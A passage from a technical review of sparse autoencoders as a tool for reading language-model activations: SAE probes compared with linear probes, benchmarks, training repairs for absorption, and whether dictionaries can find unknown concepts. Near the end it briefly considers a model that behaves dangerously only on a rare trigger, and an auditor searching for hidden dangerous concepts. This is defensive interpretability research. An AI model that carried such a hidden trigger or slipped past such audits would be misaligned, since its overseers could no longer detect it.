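Each task is a yes/no question about a short text, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a place is in Manhattan, or whether a headline appeared on the front page. The researchers included tasks they expected to be hard for any probe.

They took the activation at the last token of each text. To build an SAE probe, they ranked latents by how much their average value differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, to those latents. They compared this with a logistic regression on the activation itself and four other standard classifiers, including a small neural network.

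The researchers asked whether someone who already had the five ordinary methods would gain anything by adding SAE probes. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. This way, an advantage of SAE probes counted only if a user could have recognized it beforehand.

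With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the average because a method that scores well on the validation data by chance may do worse on the test data.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected no gain with plenty of data. They thought latents would help when training a good probe was difficult, so they tried four harder conditions:

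| Condition | What they varied | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | All methods, with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | All methods, with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |
| Shifted data | Altered test texts for 8 tasks | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |

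The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and could not be used to choose a method.

SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of the four conditions, although the procedure selected them on as many as 40 tasks in some settings. On shifted data, they often generalized worse than logistic regression, as they had with harmful intent.

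#### A latent for "living room" that only works in English

One of the shifted tasks was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent captured this concept only partly, with an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one.

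The ordinary probe was also trained only on English, yet it transferred better. So the activations seem to contain information about living rooms that is common to both languages, and the latent captures only part of it. The researchers had earlier found a latent for "control group" with the same limitation, which they attributed to the mostly English text used to train the dictionaries.

They also tried a version of the test Marks had asked for, in which someone reads the latents before a classifier may use them. For three tasks with poor transfer, OpenAI's o1 model did the reading and ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. The researchers concluded that the third task, recognizing politicians, needed all eight. The gains were small compared with the loss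 from shifting the data, so spurious latents were probably not the main problem. In the "living room" case, the relevant latent itself failed.

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might offer only a mild advantage over an ordinary probe. Their result is therefore better evidence about how useful latents are for classification than about how many of the 113 concepts have a latent. The two are related, though, since SAE probes in their earlier work tended to be more competitive on tasks that a single latent could already do.

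### How the first results changed

Kantamneni and Engels, who led the study, had first reported more favourable results in a blog post originally titled *SAE Probing*. Across more than 60 tasks, SAE probes beat the best ordinary method in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. They did best with noisy labels, winning on about 40% of tasks when 30% of the training labels were wrong and on over 60% at higher noise levels. The post now opens with a note that the results have become "substantially more negative".

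The percentages from small datasets are not strong evidence of a benefit. SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when data was scarce. A method with such variable results can win often without being a good choice, unless the user can tell in advance when it will win. The researchers also chose their dictionary, which had a million latents, because it beat the ordinary methods most often on test data. They gave the ordinary methods similar help by picking the best of the five on the test data.

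The change in the label-noise result is harder to explain. The paper found no average advantage at any noise level, but it didn't directly repeat the first experiment. It used more tasks and a much narrower dictionary, with about 16,000 latents.

#### Finding errors in a dataset

The post's most striking example was a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences and seemed more accurate than the labels in CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable based on linguists' judgements. Many of the mismatches between the latent and the labels looked like labelling errors. For example, CoLA lists "Our love their" as grammatical.

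To check the labels, the researchers used three language models to label 1,000 sentences and treated the majority label as correct. By this standard, 25% of the original labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

However, all the classifiers had about the same accuracy on the full set, so the latent's lead on the mislabelled quarter must have been offset by lower accuracy on the rest. For example, a lead of 12 percentage points on the mislabelled sentences would imply a deficit of 4 points on the other three quarters. The latent was less influenced by CoLA's labels than the trained probes were, which helps when the labels are wrong but hurts otherwise. The researchers later found that the logistic regression could also be used to find mislabelled sentences.

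In a follow-up post, Kantamneni and Engels describe this as a pattern. Latents repeatedly looked promising, but their advantage disappeared once the researchers put more effort into an ordinary method. They still found latents more convenient for inspecting datasets, because the website Neuronpedia already provides descriptions and examples. They also expected latents to reveal some flaws that would stay hidden with an ordinary probe. Someone who reads the texts that a probe scores highest will see its main cue, but could easily miss the second or third most important one.

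### Pooling over tokens

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) had found that classifiers for biology-related misuse did slightly better when they used latents rather than activations. They presented the work as preliminary, and it covered a single dataset.

Like Google DeepMind's probes for harmful intent, their classifiers used each latent's highest value across the prompt, which is called max-pooling. This suits latents, because most are zero most of the time and the maximum shows whether a latent fired at all. For their comparison, the researchers also max-pooled the activations, one dimension at a time. This suits activations poorly because it can lose the concept's direction. For example, if two tokens have the activations $(1, -2)$ and $(-2, 1)$, the pooled result is $(1, 1)$, which is far from both.

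Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving the ordinary probe a better way to combine tokens. Their attention-pooled probe learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$, and computes

$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}},$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ is the direction the probe looks for. On 60 of their tasks, they compared SAE and ordinary probes with different kinds of pooling:

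| SAE probes | Ordinary probes | Share of tasks won by SAE probes |
|---|---|---:|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

In the wider study, pooling across tokens helped latents a good deal, but more than half of the resulting wins disappeared once the ordinary probe could also use every token. The slight advantage Anthropic found may also have come from a weak baseline. It may instead have been genuine, since SAE probes do win on a few tasks, but nobody outside the company could test that dataset.

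*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* also reported positive results in 2025. It recommends SAE probes over probes on raw activations when little computing power is available at inference time. When more is available, it recommends adding a question about the monitoring task to the prompt and then probing the activations. Its SAE probes also use max-pooling, so the strength of the ordinary probe matters here too.

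Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes detecting personal information in messages to a company's AI agents. SAE probes trained on synthetic data worked much better on real data than other probes did. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but the task is realistic, and latents had failed elsewhere under similar changes in data. This appears to be the exception that Google DeepMind acknowledged, while noting that the advantage was absent on English-only data. If so, latents helped across languages in this case, whereas the "living room" latent failed because it did not cover other languages.

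Kantamneni and colleagues also discuss a positive result on safety-relevant datasets, where the classifiers could use every latent and every token but were compared only with probes on the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise against attributing the disagreement between studies to this weak baseline, because the studies also differ in their models, data, classifiers and ways of selecting latents. The comparison within Kantamneni and colleagues' own study is safer to rely on, and it shows that the choice of baseline can account for much of an apparent advantage.

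### Missing latents and wrong descriptions

Among their best latents, Kantamneni and colleagues found one that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone searching the descriptions for Italy would have concluded that the dictionary had no such latent.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, can be used to estimate how common this problem is. A language model uses written descriptions of 500 concepts to generate texts with and without each one. Methods then have to detect each concept in new texts. The table gives the average AUROC for six methods.

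| Method | AUROC |
|---|---:|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 |

Difference of means scores an activation by how far it extends along a direction computed the same way as the refusal direction. Like the linear probe and the word-count classifier, it needs labelled examples.

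The two rows for latents use the same dictionaries and differ only in how the researchers chose the latent. Choosing it by its description leaves a gap of 0.247 to the best score in the table. Choosing it with labelled examples reduces the gap to 0.025, so about 90% of the shortfall came from picking the wrong latent or from an inadequate description of what the latent responds to. For most of these concepts, the dictionary had a latent that tracked the concept fairly well.

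This result is encouraging, but the test favored the dictionaries because its 500 concepts came from their own lists of latent descriptions. A concept that a dictionary had missed completely could be included only by accident, so *AxBench* can't estimate dictionary coverage as the London boroughs can. It does show that descriptions are unreliable, since even the latents listed under the concepts' own descriptions averaged only 0.695. They would get that average if 39% were perfect and the rest performed at chance.

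A classifier using only word counts, with no access to the model, did almost as well as the best latent, which suggests that the generated texts contain telltale words. A latent could therefore score 0.917 by responding to a few typical words without representing the concept in general. The gap between the label-chosen latent and difference of means is also larger than it looks, because the latent misranks 8.3% of pairs compared with 5.8%, which is over 40% more errors.

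Wu and colleagues also tested steering, which aims to make a model write about a concept, and found that latents did worse than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels were partly responsible here too. They relabelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they checked whether the share of tokens on which the latent fired could predict the tag.

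They scored the matches with a version of F1 that treats every tag as equally rare. Ordinary F1 makes common tags look easier to match, because there are fewer untagged posts on which a latent can misfire. They calculated the adjusted score as if one post in a thousand had each tag, so for a tag that is really on one post in a hundred, each false alarm counts about ten times as much.

Steering with the best matches worked almost as well as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, but less well than prompting the model. Better labels may not explain all of the improvement, because Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. They kept only the 50 best pairs of latents and tags, after discarding latents that seemed to have little influence on the model's output. Their result shows that some latents in a dictionary work well once correctly labelled, but not whether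 any particular concept has such a latent.

### Dictionaries with random parts

A dictionary has tens of thousands of latents, and some will match a label by chance, so the best latent chosen with labels may be one of these. Korznikov and colleagues showed in synthetic experiments that dictionaries can reconstruct activations well while recovering few true features. They also trained dictionaries on real activations while keeping part of each dictionary random, and then ran the usual benchmarks.

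They restricted training in three ways:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions that latents add to the reconstruction stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each of these directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when latents fire stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

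The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. For the interpretability score, a language model described each latent from the examples that activated it most strongly, and a second model used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the latent. Fully trained BatchTopK dictionaries scored 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.87 or 0.88. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7.

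The table gives the other results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, averaged over three runs. The probing score is the accuracy of the best single latent on concepts such as professions, languages and news topics, where guessing gives 0.50. The editing task is to change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language people speak there.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
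|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the random baselines match trained dictionaries, but the two baseline scores they cite come from different dictionaries. The 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the trained dictionary, comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 on editing, against 0.72, comes from the soft-frozen one. No restricted dictionary comes that close on both. Across all their settings, the fully trained dictionary was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three runs each.

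#### What the benchmarks fail to measure

The probing result is still a serious problem for the benchmark. A dictionary with untrained directions beats guessing by 0.19, compared with 0.22 for a trained dictionary. Much of a typical probing score therefore reflects the size of the dictionary and how easy the concepts are to detect. The same may be true of scores for the latents chosen using labels in *AxBench*, and a frozen dictionary would be a useful control for this.

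This is partly because the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. Probing depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, so a latent can become a good detector of German text while adding a meaningless direction to the reconstruction. Interpretability scores miss this problem for the same reason. Freezing the encoder is a harder test, but the large number of latents helps. Among 73,728 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space, the closest one to any given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it. That is small, but it may be enough for a concept like language, which changes an activation a lot.

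Soft-frozen dictionaries are less random than the name suggests. A decoder column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In a space with this many dimensions, nearly every concept is close to perpendicular to a random start. A soft-frozen latent can therefore have a cosine of about 0.6 with a concept's direction, similar to the cosine between the main "starts with S" latent and its probe in the first-letter test. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen column has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary concept exactly, but a latent can be useful without an exact match. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which allows a component of only about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

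The editing scores should be measured from a baseline of about 0.5, because they average how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would get about half the maximum score just by leaving the other facts unchanged. The fully trained dictionary scored 0.22 above this baseline and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it, so editing does distinguish learned directions from random ones at this layer. At layer 19, even the fully trained dictionary scored just 0.51, so the close agreement between all the dictionaries there means very little.

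#### Why trained latents are not thereby random

Two dictionaries with different contents can get similar scores on a test if the test is easy enough for both. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the evaluations, not sparse autoencoders as such. In their data, the fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in every comparison.

The researchers suspect that training makes only small changes to random directions, though they don't claim to have confirmed this. In one run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of the training, when most decoder columns were still close to where they had started. It was 0.86 at the end. This shows that good reconstruction doesn't require much learning, but it leaves unknown how far the columns had moved by the end of training.

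Korznikov and colleagues' results don't justify their conclusion that TopK's earlier success was an artefact of the synthetic data. TopK recovered nearly all the true features in the synthetic test with equal frequencies, while on real activations, restricted TopK dictionaries scored nearly as well as a fully trained one. But if these benchmarks can't distinguish learned directions from random ones, the similar scores don't show that the trained dictionary failed to find the right directions.

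Better evidence must come from tests that a random dictionary would fail. One example is the test on the "short" latent, where removing its small spelling component eliminated the latent's effect on the model's answer. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train all three restricted versions on the same data and report the difference on each benchmark separately.

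## Training methods meant to repair the failures

Absorption lowers the loss of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so one way to prevent it is to change the loss. If a dictionary trained differently represents known concepts without holes, then the holes come from particular versions of the method. But if every version either has holes or avoids them only by introducing other faults, the problem may be the idea of describing an activation with a few active latents.

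### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries that sit inside one another like Russian dolls. For a dictionary of 65,536 latents, training works as follows:

1. Compute the latent values as usual and keep the largest ones, using BatchTopK.
2. Cut the list of latents at five points, so that the first 2,048 form the innermost level, the first 6,144 the next, then 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536.
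3. Reconstruct the activation five times, each time using only the latents up to one of these points.
4. Add the five errors with equal weight and train on the total.

If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of cut-off points, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2,$$

plus a standard term that keeps latents from going dead. Nobody assigns concepts to levels. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct every activation on their own, and they do this best by representing common, general concepts.

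The parent and child directions $p$ and $c$ from the toy model show why this discourages absorption. Suppose the parent's latent is in the innermost level and the child's is only in the outermost. For an input $p + c$, the errors are:

| | Clean | Absorbed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error at each of the four inner levels | 1 | 2 |
| Error at the outermost level | 0 | 0 |
| Total error | 4 | 8 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |

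Absorption still saves one active latent, but it now doubles the error, because the inner levels can't use the child's latent to make up for the parent's latent when it is inactive. This protection works only if the two latents are on different levels. If both are among the first 2,048, or both are among the 34,816 that only the outermost level uses, no level has the parent's latent without the child's, and absorption is as advantageous as before.

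In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 had latents for individual names and also a general latent for female names that still fired on the names with their own latents.

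Bussmann and colleagues then ran the first-letter test on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---:|---:|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Most scores for Matryoshka sparse autoencoders improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while scores for other designs often got worse.

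On 35 yes/no tasks about professions, sentiment, languages, code and news, the best single Matryoshka latent predicted the label better than the best BatchTopK latent at every L0. At low L0, it also outperformed the other designs.

The method takes about 50% longer to train, and its reconstructions are somewhat worse. Further experiments suggest that the repair itself, rather than poor tuning, makes them worse. With three levels instead of five, the language model predicted text better from the reconstructions, but absorption increased. With ten levels, absorption fell slightly, but prediction and interpretability scores were much worse. Giving the inner levels less weight also improved prediction but increased absorption.

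Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the problems of large dictionaries come from short-sighted training objectives and aren't fundamental. Their first-letter results support this for absorption, since the repaired dictionary is still sparse and gives each latent a single direction.

### Keeping directions apart

Another approach keeps a single level and penalizes latents that point in similar directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add this term to the loss of a BatchTopK autoencoder with $n$ latents:

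$$\frac{\gamma}{n} \sum_i \Big( \max_{j \ne i} \cos(d_i, d_j) \Big)^2$$

To save computing time, they compare latents only within random blocks of 8,192, which they redraw at every step.

In the absorbed toy dictionary, the child's column has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent's, so each of the two adds 0.5 to the sum, while in the clean dictionary they add nothing. The pressure against absorption is much weaker if the absorbed direction is a small part of the column. The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, and an overlap of that size would add about 0.014.

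The OrtSAE study compared four designs at layer 20 of two models, with an L0 of 70:

| Design | Gemma-2-2B: absorption | Gemma-2-2B: variance explained | Llama-3-8B: absorption | Llama-3-8B: variance explained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU | 0.371 | 0.784 | 0.490 | 0.704 |
| BatchTopK | 0.220 | 0.843 | 0.148 | 0.769 |
| OrtSAE | 0.095 | 0.836 | 0.070 | 0.762 |
| Matryoshka | 0.015 | 0.811 | 0.022 | 0.722 |

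Compared with BatchTopK, OrtSAE removed a little over half of the absorption and lowered explained variance by less than one percentage point. Matryoshka removed 85% to 93% of the absorption but lowered explained variance by three to five points. On probing tasks, OrtSAE did about as well as BatchTopK and Matryoshka, so reducing absorption in the letter latents didn't make its best latents better at detecting other concepts.

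Korznikov and colleagues also report that 9% of OrtSAE's latents had no close counterpart in a BatchTopK dictionary, while 1.5% of BatchTopK's latents had none in OrtSAE. They interpret the unmatched OrtSAE latents as newly discovered concepts. That is possible, but a penalty that pushes columns apart will produce unusual directions whether or not they represent anything. The average similarity between OrtSAE's columns is close to that of random columns, so low similarity by itself isn't evidence that OrtSAE recovered concepts.

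Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, object that this penalty acts on the decoder, while absorption concerns when latents fire. For each latent $i$ and its nearest neighbour $j$, they penalize

$$\cos(d_i, d_j)^2 \, \big( \lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2 \big),$$

where $Z_i$ lists the values of latent $i$ over a whole batch of tokens, and negative cosines count as zero. The toy model shows how this differs from an L1 penalty. In 100 inputs, the parent occurs 25 times, and on 5 of those the child occurs too:

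| Over 100 inputs | Clean | Absorbed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sum of latent values (L1) | 30 | 27.1 |
| Sum of the two norms | 7.2 | 7.6 |

L1 favours the absorbed dictionary over the clean one, but the norms have the opposite effect. The penalty is also zero for the clean dictionary, because its two columns are at right angles. Jin and colleagues prove that the norms work against absorption under a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they checked.

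In experiments on Gemma-2-2B, this method had less absorption and splitting than OrtSAE and reconstructed activations as well as BatchTopK. Matryoshka had even less absorption but worse reconstruction. The researchers had chosen the strongest penalty that did not worsen reconstruction. Doubling it reduced absorption further, but reconstruction began to worsen, much as it does when a Matryoshka dictionary has more levels.

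### Groups of latents for one concept

Dalili and Mahdavi's design allows each unit to have more than one direction. In GPT-2 Small, they arranged 24,576 decoder columns into 4,096 groups of six. On each token, the encoder computes six numbers for every group, and only the 20 groups with the largest overall values stay active. An active group can use all six of its columns and still count only once toward the limit of 20. A further penalty shrinks unneeded directions within a group.

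This design is meant for concepts such as weekdays, whose activations form a ring. An ordinary dictionary may need many latents to tile the ring, whereas one group can span the plane it lies in and use its coordinates to identify the day. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a dictionary with $k$ latents active at once, representing a concept that varies in $d > k$ dimensions, needs at least

$$C \left( \frac{t}{\varepsilon} \right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

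latents, where $t$ is the concept's strength, $\varepsilon$ the permitted error and $C$ a constant. With two dimensions and one active latent, making the error ten times smaller raises this minimum tenfold.

At the equivalent of an L0 of 120, the new design had a full absorption rate of 8.7% for first letters, compared with 21.4% for the best ordinary design. For word families such as weekdays and countries, its mean absorption was 23.9%, compared with 46.4% for Matryoshka, the best alternative on that test. A classifier using one group identified the specific family member, such as Tuesday, with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% using up to six BatchTopK latents.

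Reconstruction was worse, causing the language model to lose 1.3% of the predictive performance that the layer provides, compared with 0.3% to 0.4% for the other designs. Descriptions of the groups were also less accurate at predicting when they fire (83.2%, compared with 86.3% to 88.4%).

On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK did best of the ordinary designs on full first-letter absorption, so Matryoshka's large advantage on Gemma didn't carry over. Matryoshka did better than BatchTopK on word families, but only lowered the rate from 55.2% to 46.4%. The cause is unclear because the model, L0, dictionary width and scoring all differed from those in the Gemma experiments. It is therefore risky to assume that a repair that works for letters in one model will work for other concepts in other models.

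The scoring of word families also favours groups. Dalili and Mahdavi count a whole group as one unit, so if the directions for "a weekday" and "Tuesday" are in the same group, the score can't count one as absorbing the other. When they reduced the groups to two columns, family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to Matryoshka's figure. First-letter absorption, which they measured column by column, rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%. Two columns may be too few for some families, but part of the improvement with larger groups could come from scoring each group as one unit.

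Groups can also merge concepts. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons. These occupied separate regions of the group's six-dimensional space, but someone who checked only whether the group was active could not tell them apart.

The groups do capture something the model uses. When Mistral-7B was given prompts where a month name should come next, removing the month group's directions from the activation reduced the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing random directions had no effect.

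### Built-in hierarchies and selection by effect

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) separates top-level latents from low-level ones and penalizes the top level's error separately, much as Matryoshka does for its inner levels. It also pushes each top-level latent's encoder row to be orthogonal to the decoder columns of the others. This second penalty would not prevent absorption by itself, because in the absorbed toy dictionary the parent's encoder row, $p - c$, is already orthogonal to the child's decoder column, $p + c$.

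*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder so that it selects latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. A column along $p + c$ would still fit the combined input in one step, so some incentive for absorption probably remains.

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) train a Matryoshka dictionary and estimate how much each latent in the innermost level affects the language model's next-token prediction. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total estimated effect, freeze those latents' encoder rows, and retrain everything else from scratch. After seven cycles, 197 latents were kept in both of the last two selections.

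New dictionaries built around these 197 latents had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, but their interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values. In the main version, the 197 latents do not count towards the limit on active latents, which might reduce absorption by itself, but a version that counted them showed similar trends.

This selection works against rare concepts. The method ranks latents by a high percentile, such as the 99th, of their estimated effect across tokens. At the 99th percentile, a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero, however large its effect when it fires.

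### Faults that a low absorption score can hide

The OrtSAE study objects that a Matryoshka dictionary may have fewer holes but more hedging, in which a latent includes part of a related concept that has no latent of its own. Hedging is worst in narrow dictionaries, and the innermost level has to work as a dictionary of only 2,048 latents. Training pushes a parent's latent at that level to include part of any child whose latent is further out, although the outer levels pull the parent latent's direction back towards $p$. The absorption score would not detect this, because a hedged latent still fires on every occurrence of the parent.

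A low absorption score is also little evidence that rare concepts were recovered. The test covers 26 letters, all of them common, and it works by checking a general latent for gaps, which a missing London borough doesn't have. Matryoshka training may even give rare concepts lower priority, because a latent in the innermost level helps to reduce all five errors, while one that only the outermost level uses helps to reduce just one.

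In the synthetic data with long-tailed frequencies, Matryoshka recovered no more true features than BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues report that it recovered slightly more features of medium frequency, but missed some of the most frequent ones and still did not recover the rare ones. None of these methods gives rare concepts more weight in the loss.

The nested design also showed no advantage in the chess test, which used a full list of pieces and squares. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka did about as well as older designs at low L0 and slightly worse above 150. They give the worse result little weight because an L0 of 150 is unusually high for the chess model, whose activations have only 512 dimensions. But the best scores for every design came at low L0 and were similar, so nesting did not narrow the large gap between single latents and linear probes.

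Researchers have not published results for OrtSAE, the group design or the attribution-guided variant on the board-game lists. They also have not reported testing any of these repairs on London boroughs, rare chemical elements or harmful intent.

No repair has been shown to match a linear probe across these known concepts. A letter's latent with an absorption rate of zero could still miss words for other reasons or fire on the wrong ones. The probing scores are mostly for comparing dictionaries with one another. Martin-Linares and Ling note that where SAEBench compared latents with classifiers trained directly on activations, the classifiers often did as well or better when labels were available.

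## What missing known concepts imply about finding unknown ones

Researchers already know about the London boroughs, so a dictionary without latents for some of them does little harm in itself. The gaps matter because of what they may imply about concepts nobody has thought to list. The argument runs as follows:

1. The concepts researchers have tested are a sample of the concepts a model represents.
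2. Dictionaries miss a substantial share of the tested concepts.
3. Dictionaries therefore probably miss a similar share of the untested ones, including any that nobody knows about.

Missing known concepts are evidence that sparse autoencoders also miss unknown ones, mainly because the training loss has no term for whether people have a name for a concept. Whether a concept gets a latent depends on how often it occurs, how strongly the model represents it and which other concepts occur with it. An unknown concept that resembled a London borough in these respects should be about as likely to get a latent. But unknown concepts may differ from the tested ones in these same respects.

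### Whether the tested concepts are a fair sample

Many of the tested concepts are common. Every English word starts with some letter, and every game of Othello uses the same squares. Common concepts are the likeliest to have latents, so a list of them makes a dictionary look more complete than it is. Suppose a dictionary has latents for 90% of common concepts, 50% of less common ones and 10% of rare ones, and the unknown concepts include more rare ones than the tested list does:

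| | Common | Less common | Rare | Dictionary coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tested list | 50% | 30% | 20% | 62% |
| Unknown concepts | 10% | 30% | 60% | 30% |

These numbers are invented, but dictionaries for image models also do worse on rarer concepts. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) used rediscovering known concepts as a stand-in for discovering unknown ones. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on an image model's activations and looked for object classes that people had outlined in a separate collection of pictures. A class counted as covered if one latent reached 0.3 in average precision, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall.

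A plain ReLU dictionary covered 26% of the classes, and the best variant, which combined the Matryoshka and TopK designs, covered 58%. Three older unsupervised methods covered 3% to 8%. In photographs of fish, latents matched seven of ten body parts, and parts that took up little of the image were much harder to recover.

Beattie and colleagues regard good results on known concepts as a sign that the same procedure is promising for finding unknown ones. That seems reasonable for comparing methods, but the percentages don't carry over well. When they applied the best variant to a different image model, coverage of the same classes fell from 58% to 9%. Coverage could also differ greatly between known and unknown concepts in one model.

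The concepts that matter most for safety may be among the rare ones. A model might behave dangerously only in response to an unusual trigger that the autoencoder's training text never contains. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work that makes rare concepts easier to recover by selecting special training text or changing the training objective. Selecting the text helps only if someone already has an idea of what subject to look for, which seriously limits its use for finding unexpected concepts.

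A test on human concepts can also err in the other direction, by underestimating coverage. People choose the concepts, and the model may use different ones, as OthelloGPT did when it represented "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A dictionary could then do badly on the human list while covering the model's own concepts well. This can't explain every miss, because language models demonstrably use first letters and the names of people in a sentence.

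Known concepts are also easier to find because researchers have labels for them. With labels, they can test every latent and keep the best one, or combine several if one isn't enough. Someone looking for an unknown concept has to notice the right latent and understand it, usually from a written description. In *AxBench*, latents chosen by description did much worse than latents chosen with labels. If 60% of unknown concepts had latents and investigators recognized half of those latents, they would find only 30% of the concepts.

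Even without these biases, 32 boroughs is a small sample. If they were a random selection of a model's concepts, a result of 60% would be compatible with a true coverage of roughly 43% to 77%. They aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger. The argument is therefore much stronger evidence that dictionaries miss some unknown concepts than it is for any particular rate.

### Finding one hidden concept and finding them all

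How much the misses matter depends on what someone wants from the dictionary. Suppose a model has five hidden concepts that an auditor would want to know about. Carry over the 60% borough rate despite the problems above, and assume that each concept has a latent with that probability, independently of the others, and that the auditor recognizes every relevant latent. The chance of finding at least one of the five is

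$$1 - 0.4^5 \approx 99\%,$$

but the chance of finding all five is only

$$0.6^5 \approx 8\%.$$

The dictionary is excellent for discovery but poor for assurance. The auditor will almost certainly learn something new from it. However, they will probably miss at least one of the five and can't tell from the dictionary how many remain. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Coverage | At least one of five | All five |
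|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 59% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Discovery works tolerably well even at 30% coverage, but a 95% chance of finding everything requires about 99%. No test on a full list of concepts has found coverage close to 99% for single latents in a language model.

The independence assumption is doubtful. If all five concepts are rare, or all depend on a kind of text missing from the autoencoder's training data, the dictionary will tend to miss them together. In the extreme case, there is a 60% chance that it has latents for all five and a 40% chance that it has latents for none. The chance of finding at least one then falls from 99% to 60%, and the chance of finding all five rises from 8% to 60%.

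Training several dictionaries from different random seeds would recover some of the concepts that a single dictionary misses because of its seed. If misses were independent, a second dictionary would raise coverage from 60% to 84%. But a concept that is too rare for one dictionary will usually be too rare for another of the same size, so the real gain would be smaller.

A search that finds nothing still counts for something. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular kind of dangerous concept. If the dictionary would reveal the concept 60% of the time, an empty search lowers that chance to

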